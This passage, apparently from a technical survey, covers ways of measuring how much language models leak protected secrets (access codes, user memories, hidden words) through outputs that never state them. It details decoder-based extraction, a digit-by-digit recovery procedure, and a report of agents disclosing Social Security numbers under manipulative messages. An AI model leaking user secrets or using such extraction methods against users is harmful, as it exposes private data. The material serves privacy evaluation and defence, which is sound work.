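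The classifier can be a neural network that reads whole replies, so the method can be used on long text, but with weaker guarantees. By the paper's formula, about 790 test pairs are enough to measure a given classifier's success rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. A second formula gives the number of training pairs needed to guarantee that the classifier is close to the best one in its class. That number depends on how many different classifiers the class contains, and for a network with a million 16-bit parameters it is about nine billion. In practice the estimates were much more accurate than these worst-case formulas suggest, but a few thousand replies don't guarantee that the classifier is nearly as good as it could be.

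### Neural estimators of mutual information

Another family of methods estimates mutual information without guessing the secret. A neural network f, called a critic, scores pairs of a secret and an output. It learns to give high scores to pairs from the same run and low scores to pairs that the experimenter has shuffled. The best known of these estimators, MINE, rests on the inequality

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x,y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big],$$

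where the result is in nats. NWJ uses a related inequality. InfoNCE has the critic pick the real partner of an output from k candidates, and can never return more than ln k.

The exponential makes MINE unreliable. A rare shuffled pair with a very high score can dominate the second average, and an event with probability 1/N is missing from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) also found a mistake in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. They compared the estimators on artificial data with known mutual information, using 128 samples per training step. The table gives their results in bits.

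| True value | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

These results are best cases, because the researchers tuned each method to match the true value as closely as possible. The last column shows their own method, which trains one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. It was the only accurate method, but in general its estimate can be too high or too low.

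*Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) describes the same trade-off in radio communication, where MINE has high variance and InfoNCE underestimates large values. It adds that when the observed signal has many components, the critic's scores can overflow numerically or the estimate can stop rising.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies all three estimators to language models, with the text model RoBERTa as the critic. It estimates the mutual information between what an attacker can see and whether an attack succeeds, and reports the largest of the three values as a conservative estimate. Each value is a noisy estimate of a lower bound, so taking the maximum, which would be valid for exact bounds, favours upward errors. If three independent estimates average 1 bit and each has a standard error of 0.2 bits, their maximum averages 1.17 bits.

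### The bound behind trained decoders

Experiments with planted secrets mostly use a simpler method. The experimenter trains a decoder that reads an output y and gives a probability q(x | y) for every possible secret, then measures its average loss on fresh runs. This loss is the cross-entropy

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(x \mid y)}\right].$$

A decoder that knew the true posterior p(x | y) would have an average loss of H(X|Y), the uncertainty that remains after the output. Any other decoder does worse by

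$$L(q) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y) \sum_x p(x \mid y) \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y)}{q(x \mid y)} \ge 0.$$

The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative. It follows that

$$I(X;Y) \ge H(X) - L(q).$$

Agent A, which reveals only the first digit of the two-digit code, leaks 3.32 bits. A decoder that gives each of the ten remaining codes a probability of 10% has a loss of 3.32 bits, so the bound is 6.64 − 3.32 = 3.32 bits, which equals the true leakage. A less confident decoder might put half its probability on those ten codes and spread the rest over the other 90. The right code then gets 5%, the loss is 4.32 bits and the bound drops to 2.32 bits. An overconfident decoder can have a loss above 6.64 bits, which makes the bound negative and useless.

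The inequality holds for the decoder's expected loss, and the loss on a test sample varies around that value. The inequality can fail badly on the training data, where a decoder that has memorised every reply may have a loss near zero.

Fairoze and colleagues add up the losses for separate digits. The resulting bound is valid, but it can miss leakage that involves several digits at once. If a reply reveals only whether the two digits are equal, each digit on its own is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the bound is zero. Predicting the second digit from both the reply and the true first digit avoids this problem.

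Accuracy gives a similar bound, because no decoder's expected accuracy can exceed the Bayes vulnerability. If a decoder guesses the code correctly 8% of the time, then, apart from sampling error, the min-entropy leakage is at least log<sub>2</sub>(0.08/0.01) = 3 bits.

### Why a failed decoder proves little

Both bounds are lower bounds on leakage. A successful decoder shows that an observer can learn something about the secret, but a decoder that does no better than chance may be a bad decoder. Suppose an agent ends its emails with a standard cryptographic hash of the nine-digit number. A decoder trained on a few thousand examples would find no pattern, so the measured leakage would be zero. But an observer who recognised the hash could compute it for all billion possible numbers and find the one that matches.

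For two of the models that Fairoze and colleagues tested, decoders for two-digit secrets stayed at chance however many examples they were trained on. The researchers attribute this to the channel rather than a lack of data. The lack of improvement with more data supports that explanation for the decoders they tried, but a different kind of decoder might still succeed.

Even accuracy below chance can indicate leakage. Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word to hide and had them write a story, then asked a second model which of two words was the secret. The writing models avoided the secret so strongly that reversing the second model's answer often gave the right word. If a guesser is right in 30% of such tests, an observer who always picks the other word is right in 70%. The experimenter must decide before looking at the test data whether to reverse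 the guesses, because otherwise every chance deviation from 50% would look like a leak.

An experimenter who can calculate the probability of each output under every secret doesn't need a decoder. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani do this for their privacy method, where the secret is which of 128 versions of a model is the real one. They compute the true posterior over the versions and average its entropy over many sessions, which estimates the leakage itself rather than a lower bound on it.

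The same calculation would work for the two-digit code if the model's weights were available. The experimenter records a reply and computes its probability with each of the 100 possible codes in the context. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over codes. Each reply requires one evaluation per possible secret, which is feasible for 100 codes but not for the nine-digit number. The calculation also becomes much harder if the model reasons in hidden text before replying, because the probability of the reply is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

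### Certifying a large leak

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on any method that returns a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose the bound is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution of secrets and outputs. With N samples, where N is at least 50, there is then at least a 96% probability that the bound is no higher than

$$2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats.}$$

That is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying a leak of all 29.9 bits of the nine-digit number would take at least 2,600 samples, and certifying a leak of 100 bits would take about 92 trillion. If an agent reproduced word for word a medical letter with 500 bits of uncertainty, certifying the full leak this way would take about 10<sup>74</sup> samples.

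The limit comes from uncertainty about the secret's own distribution. If all N letters in a sample are different, the source might have 2<sup>500</sup> possible letters or only some multiple of N<sup>2</sup>, since either would rarely produce a repeat. Mutual information can't exceed the secret's entropy, so a method that must not overestimate in either case can't report more than the entropy of the smaller source. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a stricter limit of ln N nats for methods that compare samples from two unknown distributions, as MINE does with real and shuffled pairs. Certifying 29.9 bits with such a method would take a billion samples.

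An experimenter who generates the secrets at random escapes this limit, because H(X) is then known and only the decoder's loss has to come from data. If no single loss can exceed F bits, the average loss on N fresh runs is within

$$F \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ, as McAllester and Stratos show. Suppose the secret is a random 500-bit key that the agent copies into its reply. If the decoder reads the key but puts half its probability on a uniform guess as insurance, no loss exceeds 501 bits, and the margin for 1,000 runs at 95% confidence is 21.5 bits. The experiment certifies a leak of more than 470 bits. Real letters don't allow this, since nobody knows their entropy.

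### Choosing the best result

Reporting the best test score from many combinations of decoder and prompt tends to overstate the leakage. Suppose an agent leaks nothing, and an experimenter pairs six decoders with 18 prompts and tests each of the 108 combinations on 100 random codes. Each combination gets one code right on average. If the combinations are independent, the probability that at least one gets four or more right is over 85%, and that score would look like a min-entropy leakage of at least 2 bits.

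This matters for current results because Fairoze and colleagues report the best case over 18 prompts and several decoders, with about 100 secrets in the test set. Luck can't explain the large leaks, such as when a decoder gets every two-digit secret right. For Claude Opus 4.6, the remaining loss of 2.06 bits would correspond to a leak of 4.58 bits. If no loss could exceed 10 bits, the margin for a single decoder and 100 secrets is 1.36 bits, and allowing for 108 attempts raises it to 2.05 bits, which still leaves a leak of at least 2.5 bits. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the best loss was 6.52 bits, compared with 6.64 for uniform guessing, and that difference is far too small to be evidence of a leak.

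Correcting for 108 attempts means dividing δ by 108. It is better to choose the prompt and decoder on a separate validation set and then use the test set only once.

### Secrets in both training and test data

Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 two-digit secrets at random and split the draws into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of each draw's replies in the same set. All 63 different values in the test set also occurred in training. This overlap is fair for a two-digit code, because a real observer could also practise on all 100 values. But the test doesn't show that a decoder can recognise a code it has never seen, which an attack on a longer number requires. At four digits, five of the 98 test values had occurred in training, and at eight digits none had.

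Splitting runs on the same input between the training and test sets is an error when something else in the output identifies the secret. Suppose an experimenter runs the agent several times on each of 200 medical letters, then puts some runs on the same letter into the training set and others into the test set. If the replies legitimately contain the patient's name, the decoder can learn in training that a particular patient has diabetes and repeat it in the test. It would score well even if no reply depended on the diagnosis. All runs on one letter therefore belong in the same set.

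An experimenter can check a leakage estimate by randomly reassigning the secrets to the outputs and repeating the whole analysis, including training and selection. Any leakage that remains must come from the analysis. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits of mutual information between paired, related news articles, and −2.4 bits after shuffling the pairs. The tool leakiEst, by Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, formally tests whether the apparent leakage is consistent with zero.

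Shuffling can't detect a flaw in how the experimenter collected the data. If the log file mistakenly includes the code next to the reply, the decoder will succeed on the real data and fail on the shuffled data, as it would with a true leak. To catch this, the experimenter can run the agent without the code in its context and still record which code the run would have had. If the decoder can predict these codes, the information must come from somewhere other than the agent.

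### An experiment on the two-digit code

An experiment that applies these precautions to the assistant with the access code could go as follows.

1. Fix the model version, the instructions, the request (for example, a recipe) and the sampling settings. Decide what the observer sees. If the observer will receive ten replies about the same code, one sample consists of all ten.
2. Run the assistant 10,000 times, each time in a new session with a freshly drawn random code. Random order matters, because a decoder could otherwise exploit a change in the service halfway through.
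3. Put 6,000 runs into a training set, 2,000 into a validation set and 2,000 into a test set.
4. Train several decoders, including one that only counts digits and one that fine-tunes a language model on the full text. Choose one on the validation set. Mix its probabilities with a uniform guess, in the ratio 90 to 10, so that every code gets at least 0.1% and no loss exceeds 9.97 bits.
5. Run the chosen decoder on the test set once, and report the average loss and the accuracy with their confidence intervals.
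6. Shuffle the codes and repeat steps 4 and 5, 19 times in all. If the agent leaks nothing, the real result will beat all 19 shuffled ones only one time in 20. Then collect a smaller set of runs without the code in the context and test the decoder on those.

Suppose the test loss is 5.60 bits and the decoder gets 120 of the 2,000 codes right. The estimated bound on mutual information is 6.64 − 5.60 = 1.04 bits. The margin at 95% confidence is 0.30 bits, so the leakage is at least 0.74 bits. The decoder's accuracy is 6%, with an interval from about 5% to 7%, so the min-entropy leakage is at least 2.3 bits.

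The size of the test set determines which leaks the experiment can detect. Agent B, which reveals the whole code in a tenth of its runs, leaks 0.66 bits of mutual information, but a perfect decoder would certify only 0.35 bits. The decoder's accuracy would still be clearly above chance, with about 218 correct guesses where chance would give 20. A leak of 0.1 bits spread evenly over all runs would go undetected because it is smaller than the margin for the loss. Reducing that margin to 0.03 bits would require 100 times as many test runs.

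## Leakage found in outputs that never state the secret

Fairoze and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one just outlined on two models each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They collected the main data in April 2026, so the models tested are no longer the companies' strongest.

### Eight models with a number to protect

The system prompt gave the model a secret code of one, two, four or eight random digits and told it not to reveal the code, hint at it or encode it. A user then made one of 18 harmless requests for text containing numbers, such as a list of 20 random numbers, a basketball box score or a recipe with exact measurements. For each model and code length, the researchers drew 1,000 codes, and for each code they collected ten replies to every request. They trained separate decoders for each model, mostly by fine-tuning a small language model to predict the digits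 from the replies.

| Length of code | Best recovery | Blind guess | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100% of codes, on six models | 10% | 3.3 of 3.3 bits |
| 2 digits | 100% of codes, on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 6.6 of 6.6 bits |
| 4 digits | 82% of codes on Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% | 13.0 and 12.1 of 13.3 bits |
| 8 digits | 41% of digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of digits | Depends on how the errors fall |

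A blind guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A success rate of 82% is 8,200 times as high, which corresponds to log<sub>2</sub> 8,200 = 13.0 bits of leakage. Sampling error aside, these figures are lower bounds on the leakage.

The 41% average for eight digits can't be converted to bits in the same way, because agents that leak very different amounts could produce it. An agent that revealed the whole number in about a third of runs and nothing in the rest would leak 25 bits, while one that always revealed just under three of the eight digits would leak about 9. The leading digit was by far the easiest to recover. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best decoder got it right every time, which alone means a leak of 3.3 bits.

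The 82% came from a procedure that recovers the code one digit at a time. The observer asks for 100 random numbers that begin with the digits found so far, and a decoder predicts the next digit from the reply. None of the test codes had appeared in training. The procedure raised the recovery rate on Opus 4.6 from 44% to 82%, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro the rate was only 23%, compared with 44% for fixed requests.

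Fairoze and colleagues report that decoders did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 nano leaked little even at one digit, where decoders were right 37% of the time, but Grok 4.1 Fast leaked 99% of single digits. They also report that the first digit of an eight-digit code was recoverable more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano. Luck would almost never produce 30 correct guesses in 100 when the chance rate is 10%, so Grok 4.1 Fast seems to have leaked the first digit even though decoders couldn't recover the whole code more often than chance.

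### Perfect recovery with two bits of doubt

On Opus 4.6, decoders recovered every two-digit code in the test set, yet the lowest cross-entropy was 2.06 bits. The two figures are the best results over different set-ups, and a decoder can guess correctly with low confidence, so the 2.06-bit figure is weak evidence about the channel.

The accuracy gives a better bound on mutual information here than the cross-entropy does. Fano's inequality, rearranged, limits the remaining uncertainty when the observer's error rate is e:

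$$H(X \mid Y) \le h(e) + e \log_2(|X| - 1),$$

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With no errors on about 100 test codes, and an allowance for having tried 108 combinations of request and decoder, the true error rate is below 8% with 95% confidence. At most 0.9 bits of uncertainty then remain, so the replies carry at least 5.7 bits about the code. The cross-entropy suggests only 4.58.

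### Which requests leak

The harmless requests in these headline results were mostly for random numbers of the same length as the code, so the observer must know how long the code is. When the codes had two digits, lists and grids of such numbers leaked most. The decoders detected nothing in any model's replies to open-ended requests, including the one for a recipe. Someone who only receives an email from the assistant would therefore learn much less than someone who can ask it for random numbers.

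A second test used a one-digit code and 178 real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers gave their decoders only certain features of the replies, and repeated each test after deleting every digit from the text so that no decoder could read the code directly. On Opus 4.6, a decoder using sentence embeddings of the replies without digits identified the code 61% of the time, a leak of 2.6 out of 3.3 bits. On GPT-5.4, a decoder using only features of the replies' length was right 41% of the time, with or without digits in the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked most through the digits, and a decoder that only counted them was right 70% of the time. Decoding accuracy reached 26% even on GPT-5.4 nano.

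None of the 42 control decoders, which the researchers trained on shuffled codes, did significantly better than chance. The test had only 80 held-out cases, and all ten possible codes occurred in training. It shows that ordinary requests can leak something, but the secret was only one digit, and the two-digit results for open-ended requests suggest that this kind of leak shrinks quickly as the secret gets longer.

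An observer can afford to train a decoder. At list prices, the replies needed to train a two-digit decoder cost between $3 and $523, depending on the model, and those for the four-digit procedure on Opus 4.6 cost about $5,000. Once trained, a decoder works against every user of the model it was trained on.

### The number that never comes up

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the models leak because they avoid the number they are protecting. Suppose an assistant writes 100 random two-digit numbers but avoids its access code. Each of the other 99 values has about a 36% chance of being absent by chance. An observer who knows that the assistant avoids the code can rule out every value that appears, which leaves about 37 candidates, including the code. The list therefore leaks log<sub>2</sub>(100/37), or 1.4 bits. After 300 numbers, about six candidates remain.

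Fairoze and colleagues measure avoidance as

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}},$$

where P(secret) is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that equal the code. A value of 1 means that the model never writes the code, and 0 means that it writes it as often as chance would.

Across the eight models, suppression and leakage have a rank correlation of 0.95, which would occur by chance about once in 900 times, but most of this correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three models that leaked clearly in this comparison, the correlation falls to 0.50, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few models. GPT-5.4 suppresses its code more than Opus 4.6 does (0.69 against 0.63) but leaks less.

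The code's absence from the list also can't fully explain the leak. If a model never wrote its two-digit code but otherwise chose 300 numbers uniformly, an observer would guess the code correctly about one time in five. The decoders succeeded every time on Opus 4.6, even though it still wrote its code at 37% of the chance rate. With four-digit codes, the absence reveals only 0.014 bits, because a list of 100 random numbers leaves some 9,900 of the 10,000 values unused. To leak 12 or 13 bits, the model must change more than whether it writes the exact code. For example, it might avoid all numbers that begin with the same digit as the code. About 20 of 200 random numbers should begin with a 7, so if none does, an observer can be almost certain that the code does. That would fit the finding that the leading digit is the most exposed.

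A test with several numbers in the context, only one of them protected, better supports the avoidance explanation. On four models, the decoders recovered the protected two-digit number far more often than chance, including 54% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 49% on GPT-5.4. They recovered the unprotected numbers about 1% of the time, which is the chance rate. So a number leaks into a list of random numbers because it is protected, not merely because it is in the context.

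Recovery in the same test depended on the setting and the model. When the code was an account PIN on one line of a memory file, amid a biography full of other numbers, recovery fell from 38% to 3% on Opus 4.6 and from 49% to 1% on GPT-5.4, but stayed at 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recovery was lower throughout than in the main experiment, probably because the test codes were not in the decoders' training data. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the decoders had identified 98.5% of digits when trained on all 100 codes, but they recovered only 1.4% of unfamiliar codes. A decoder that had learned to find the missing number should also work on new codes, so Sonnet's replies seem to vary with the code in ways specific to each value.

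### Instructions that increase leakage

If protection causes the leak, a more forceful instruction should make it worse. The researchers tested this by applying decoders trained under their standard instruction to replies written under four others. The table gives the share of digits recovered from two-digit codes, where chance is 10%.

| Instruction | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
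| A long, formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| A firm rule, with the code placed after it | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| The standard instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One line asking to keep the code private | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| A PIN in a memory file marked confidential | 4% | 8% | 66% |

On Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the measured leak nearly disappears under the casual wordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely avoids its code under every wording, yet still leaks it each time. Each figure comes from only ten test codes, so the order of the top three rows is uncertain, but the drop to the bottom two is too large to be chance. The drop may not mean that the casual wordings leak less, because a decoder trained on replies to the standard instruction may be unable to detect a different trace left by the casual one. Values below 10% could indicate a reversed signal in other experiments, but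 they don't here. The test codes were missing from the training data, so a decoder that falls back on the digits it saw most often will pick digits that are rarer in the test.

Leakage also seems to depend on training. OLMo-3-32B-Think is an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. For two-digit codes, the cross-entropy was 2.91 bits for the base model, which has learned only to continue text. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered it by 0.98 bits, training on preferences between answers had no clear effect, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it by another 0.52 bits, leaving the final model at 1.37. Fairoze and colleagues interpret this as a sign that better instruction-following increases leakage. But the base model already leaked at least 3.7 of the 6.64 bits, before most of the training that makes a model obey a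 request for secrecy. It may have leaked through a different mechanism, by simply repeating the code's digits.

The paper proposes making the output distribution nearly independent of the protected value. Developers could train for this directly when the possible values form a short list. For free text, nobody can list the alternatives, and the paper suggests that formal guarantees on the generation process, like those of differential privacy, may be necessary.

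All of these results concern an observer who sends only harmless requests. When an attacker sent manipulative messages, a realistic personal agent disclosed a complete Social Security number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model disclosed the number when asked for it directly.

### Facts about people

Many users keep facts about their health or finances in their assistant's memory. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether user memories leak, using the profile of one invented user from an existing benchmark. Opus 4.6 wrote routine letters and emails with 15 randomly selected memories in its context, and the trained classifier had to tell whether a given memory had been among them. The classifier had an advantage of 0.319, compared with 0.058 for the LLM judge.

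In one example, the model writes an email to a review committee explaining a change in the user's productivity. The email mentions four days of leave for court appearances, and both the judge and the classifier detect that memory. The context also contains a memory that the user read two books about adoption. The email doesn't mention adoption, but the classifier still detects that memory.

All 15 memories belong to a single profile, which severely limits the result because the classifier could learn how this one user's letters change when a particular memory is present. An observer would have to know the rest of the profile to train such a classifier, and the experiment does not show that it would work on a stranger. The classifier also detects only whether the assistant was given a memory, not whether the memory is true.

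In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ten invented users, with an observer that has no training on the model. The assistant's memory contains three records that point to a sensitive attribute, such as receipts or notes that suggest diabetes. The assistant replies to a routine request, for example from a travel coordinator booking a hotel. The observer, a second model, reads only the request and the reply, then makes three guesses at the user's sensitive attributes. The result is again an advantage: how often the observer names the attribute when the records are present, minus how often it does so when they are absent.

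When the system prompt told them to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the recipient's advantage was still 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3%, respectively. The instruction did reduce leakage here, since the advantage without it was higher for every model, at 40.8% for GPT-6.1-Sol. The assistants leaked the attribute by making helpful requests that the task did not require, such as a refrigerator for medical supplies, a low-sodium meal or a seat near the restroom.

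The rates overstate what one email reveals, because a case counts as a leak if any of five sampled replies leads to a correct guess. The contrast with direct disclosure also depends on a narrow definition, which counts a reply as direct only if it contains a word from a fixed list, such as "diabetes" or "T1D". Huang and colleagues class a mention of taking insulin on board a plane as indirect, though most readers would call it a plain disclosure. Their benchmark thus measures hints that a person could notice, whereas the classifier in the single-profile test detected traces that apparently no reader would.

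### Stories around a hidden word

Many secrets are concepts rather than numbers, and Holtzman and Peter West tested how these affect creative writing. They gave each of seven models a secret word, such as "lighthouse", "patience" or "invoice", and asked for a short story. No story contained its secret word. A guesser, normally another copy of the same model, then saw two stories with different secrets and had to say which belonged to a given word, a task where random guessing is right 50% of the time. In a harder test, the guesser saw one story and had 20 attempts to name the word, without a list to choose from.

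| Writer | Told not to mention or hint at the word | Told to avoid everything associated with it | Word named within 20 attempts (first instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
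| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

Under the first instruction, most models wrote stories that hinted at the secret. Opus 4.6, hiding "lighthouse", described an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Under the second, they steered away from the secret, and a story about "patience" became one about a man who smashes plates and speeds down a highway. Reversing the guesser's answers for GPT-5.4 would make 91% of them correct, a leak of 0.87 bits out of a possible one bit for a choice between two stories.

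The second instruction barely protects against an observer who has two candidates in mind and knows how the model behaves. It helps much more against a guesser who has to name the word outright, reducing the number of words named from 45 in 210 attempts to 2. A reader can learn very little from the absence of lighthouses about which of thousands of other subjects the writer had in mind.

The 420 comparisons per model come from only 15 stories, paired in every possible way, so one odd story affects 56 comparisons. The published significance tests treat all 420 as independent. A score of 42% is weak evidence by itself, though GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% with two other word lists.

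One result contradicts a simple version of the avoidance explanation. When the prompt said "your word is X" and didn't ask for secrecy, guessers matched stories to words 97–100% of the time for four of the five models tested. Asking for secrecy lowered this rate for all four but made no difference for Opus 4.6, which stayed at 78%. The word's presence therefore causes most of this leak. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that irrelevant details in a prompt influenced what 13 models wrote, with no secrecy involved. An unprotected number, however, had no visible effect on a list of random numbers. A story offers many choices of setting and character that a word can influence, while a list of numbers offers few. Models therefore seem to leak both when the context influences what they write and when they avoid what they must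 protect.

Avoiding a secret can leak information about it because the model still has to process the concept it avoids. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept the model has been told to suppress remains recoverable from its internal states, less clearly than one it mentions but far more clearly than one that is absent. When Sonnet 4.6 had to avoid all associations with its secret word, it defaulted to stories about lighthouse keepers for 10 or 11 of the 15 words, but for the secret "lighthouse" it wrote about a hospital waiting room. An observer who knows this habit and the list of words can raise the probability of "lighthouse" from 7% to 20% or more after seeing a story without a lighthouse.

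Telling the model to concentrate on a decoy word shifted some of the leakage to the decoy. With Llama 4, guessers' accuracy on the real secret fell to chance, and they found the decoy 71% of the time. Five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only for Llama 4, and short jokes did not leak clearly for any model.

Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and a joke about a library for the other four. If each word reliably produces the same joke, the choice of joke carries 0.84 bits about the word, which a decoder trained on past jokes could use but an untrained guesser can miss. If the choice is random, it carries no information about the word, and one joke per word is too few to tell which is the case. Without a secret, the model told the library joke all 15 times, so the atoms joke might reveal that there is a secret, although the two system prompts also differed in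 other ways.

### Hints scored by a simulated observer

In some settings an agent is supposed to reveal a little. Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, adapted a party game in which a player must show the other players that they know a secret word, without giving it away to the one player who doesn't. The model sees up to 12 words from a category, one of them the secret, and writes a hint of at most five words. An observer model then reads the hint and the list and gives each word a probability. If the secret gets probability p and the list has n words, the leakage score is

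$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0, \frac{p - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}\right),$$

so that chance scores 0 and certainty 1. A second model, which knows the secret, has to pick out the hint from among five decoys, and a similar formula turns its probability into a score for usefulness.

This score uses the observer's probabilities, so it is closer to the measures of quantitative information flow than a count of right and wrong guesses is. The average of p is the success rate of an observer who picks each word with its stated probability. Opus 4.6 has a leakage score of 69%, which for 12 words corresponds to an average p of about 72%, compared with 8% for a blind guess. That is a leak of roughly 3.1 of the 3.6 bits available. The score has a small upward bias because it counts below-chance probabilities as 0, so they can't offset probabilities that are above chance by luck. Random words, which reveal nothing,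 still score 8%.

| Hints written by | Usefulness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 12% |
| People | 91% | 34% |

People appear to be much better at the game, but the comparison favours them because three people wrote a hint for each secret and Avsian and Heck counted only the best-scoring one. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided revealing its secrets by writing hints that were almost as useless as random words.

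A high score here is also a different kind of failure from a leak in a list of random numbers. The model is following instructions to write a message that strongly hints at the secret, and it reveals too much. In the other experiments, the model has no reason to reveal anything about the secret.

### Does leakage grow with size?

Fairoze and colleagues state that more capable models leak more. Their strongest evidence comes from the training stages of OLMo and from comparing GPT-5.4, which leaks, with the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, which hardly does. They couldn't test the effect of size directly because the companies don't publish it. Instead, they compared models' rankings on a public leaderboard with how varied the models' random digits were, a property they associate with leakage. Higher-ranked models had less varied digits, but the result loses statistical significance if either of two models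 is left out, and they call it only suggestive.

Holtzman and West compared open models of different sizes. Guessers couldn't match stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to their secret words, but they matched stories by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 84% of the time. In the Gemma 3 family, the figure rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. They cite *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) for the same trend in models that aren't given a secret. Part of the increase may come from better guessing, because by default each model guessed at its own stories, and a small model may fail because it reads poorly even if its stories leak. Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself, so the choice of guesser does affect the result.

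SNEAK avoids that problem by using the same three observer models for every writer, but it doesn't compare sizes within a family. Consistent with the trend, Gemma-3-27B, the smallest model tested, leaked less than much larger models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and was about as useful to its ally as Qwen. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit the trend as well, since its leakage (57%) was slightly lower than Gemma's and its hints were much less useful. Extra reasoning before the hint had no consistent effect either, lowering Gemma's leakage from 59% to 48% but raising GPT-5.4's from 50% to 68%.

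The ranking of the models also changes with the task. Decoders identified 99.5% of GPT-5.4's two-digit secrets digit by digit, but guessers learned almost nothing about the secret word from its stories unless it was trying hard to hide the word. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that leaked most when the secrets were numbers, but it leaked least in SNEAK. A defender can't infer how much a model will leak in one task from its size or from its score on a different task.

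## Estimating flow from a model's internal sensitivity

Because leakage varies from task to task, a defender who relies on decoders has to train a new one, on thousands of runs, for each kind of request. Someone who has the model's weights can instead use model-training software to compute derivatives from a single prompt. These derivatives give the rate at which an output changes with each number in the input. In June 2026, Štorek and colleagues used them to define Geometric Information Flow (GIF), a score in bits for how strongly each part of a prompt affects the next token.

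### How GIF computes a score

GIF is based on how much an observer of the next token could learn about a small random disturbance of the prompt. It disturbs a span T, a run of neighbouring tokens such as a calendar entry. Each token's embedding has d numbers, so a span of |T| tokens has d<sub>T</sub> = |T| × d numbers. GIF adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance τ to each of these numbers and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The mutual information I(U;Y) between the noise U and the next token Y measures how much the observer could learn.

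Computing it exactly would require averaging the model's output over all possible noise. GIF instead approximates how a small change u in the span's numbers affects each stage of the model.

1. The hidden state changes by about Ju. The Jacobian J is a table of derivatives, with one row for each number in the hidden state and one column for each number in the span.
2. The scores of the tokens in the vocabulary change by WJu, where W is the matrix that turns the hidden state into scores.
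3. The next-token probabilities change by an amount that depends on the Fisher information F = diag(p) − pp<sup>⊤</sup>. Here p lists the current probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with these on its diagonal and zeroes elsewhere. If the scores change by s, then s<sup>⊤</sup>Fs is the variance of s over tokens drawn from p. It is zero if every score rises by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities as they were.

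Together, these steps give the matrix

$$M = J^\top W^\top F\, W J,$$

and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the disturbed and the original next-token distribution is about ½u<sup>⊤</sup>Mu nats. M therefore describes which disturbances are visible in the output.

Finally, GIF replaces the model with a simpler channel that multiplies U by a matrix, chosen to give the same M, and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1. The mutual information of this stand-in has a known formula, which GIF uses as its score:

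$$\text{GIF}(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \det(I + \tau M) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \log_2(1 + \tau \lambda_i).$$

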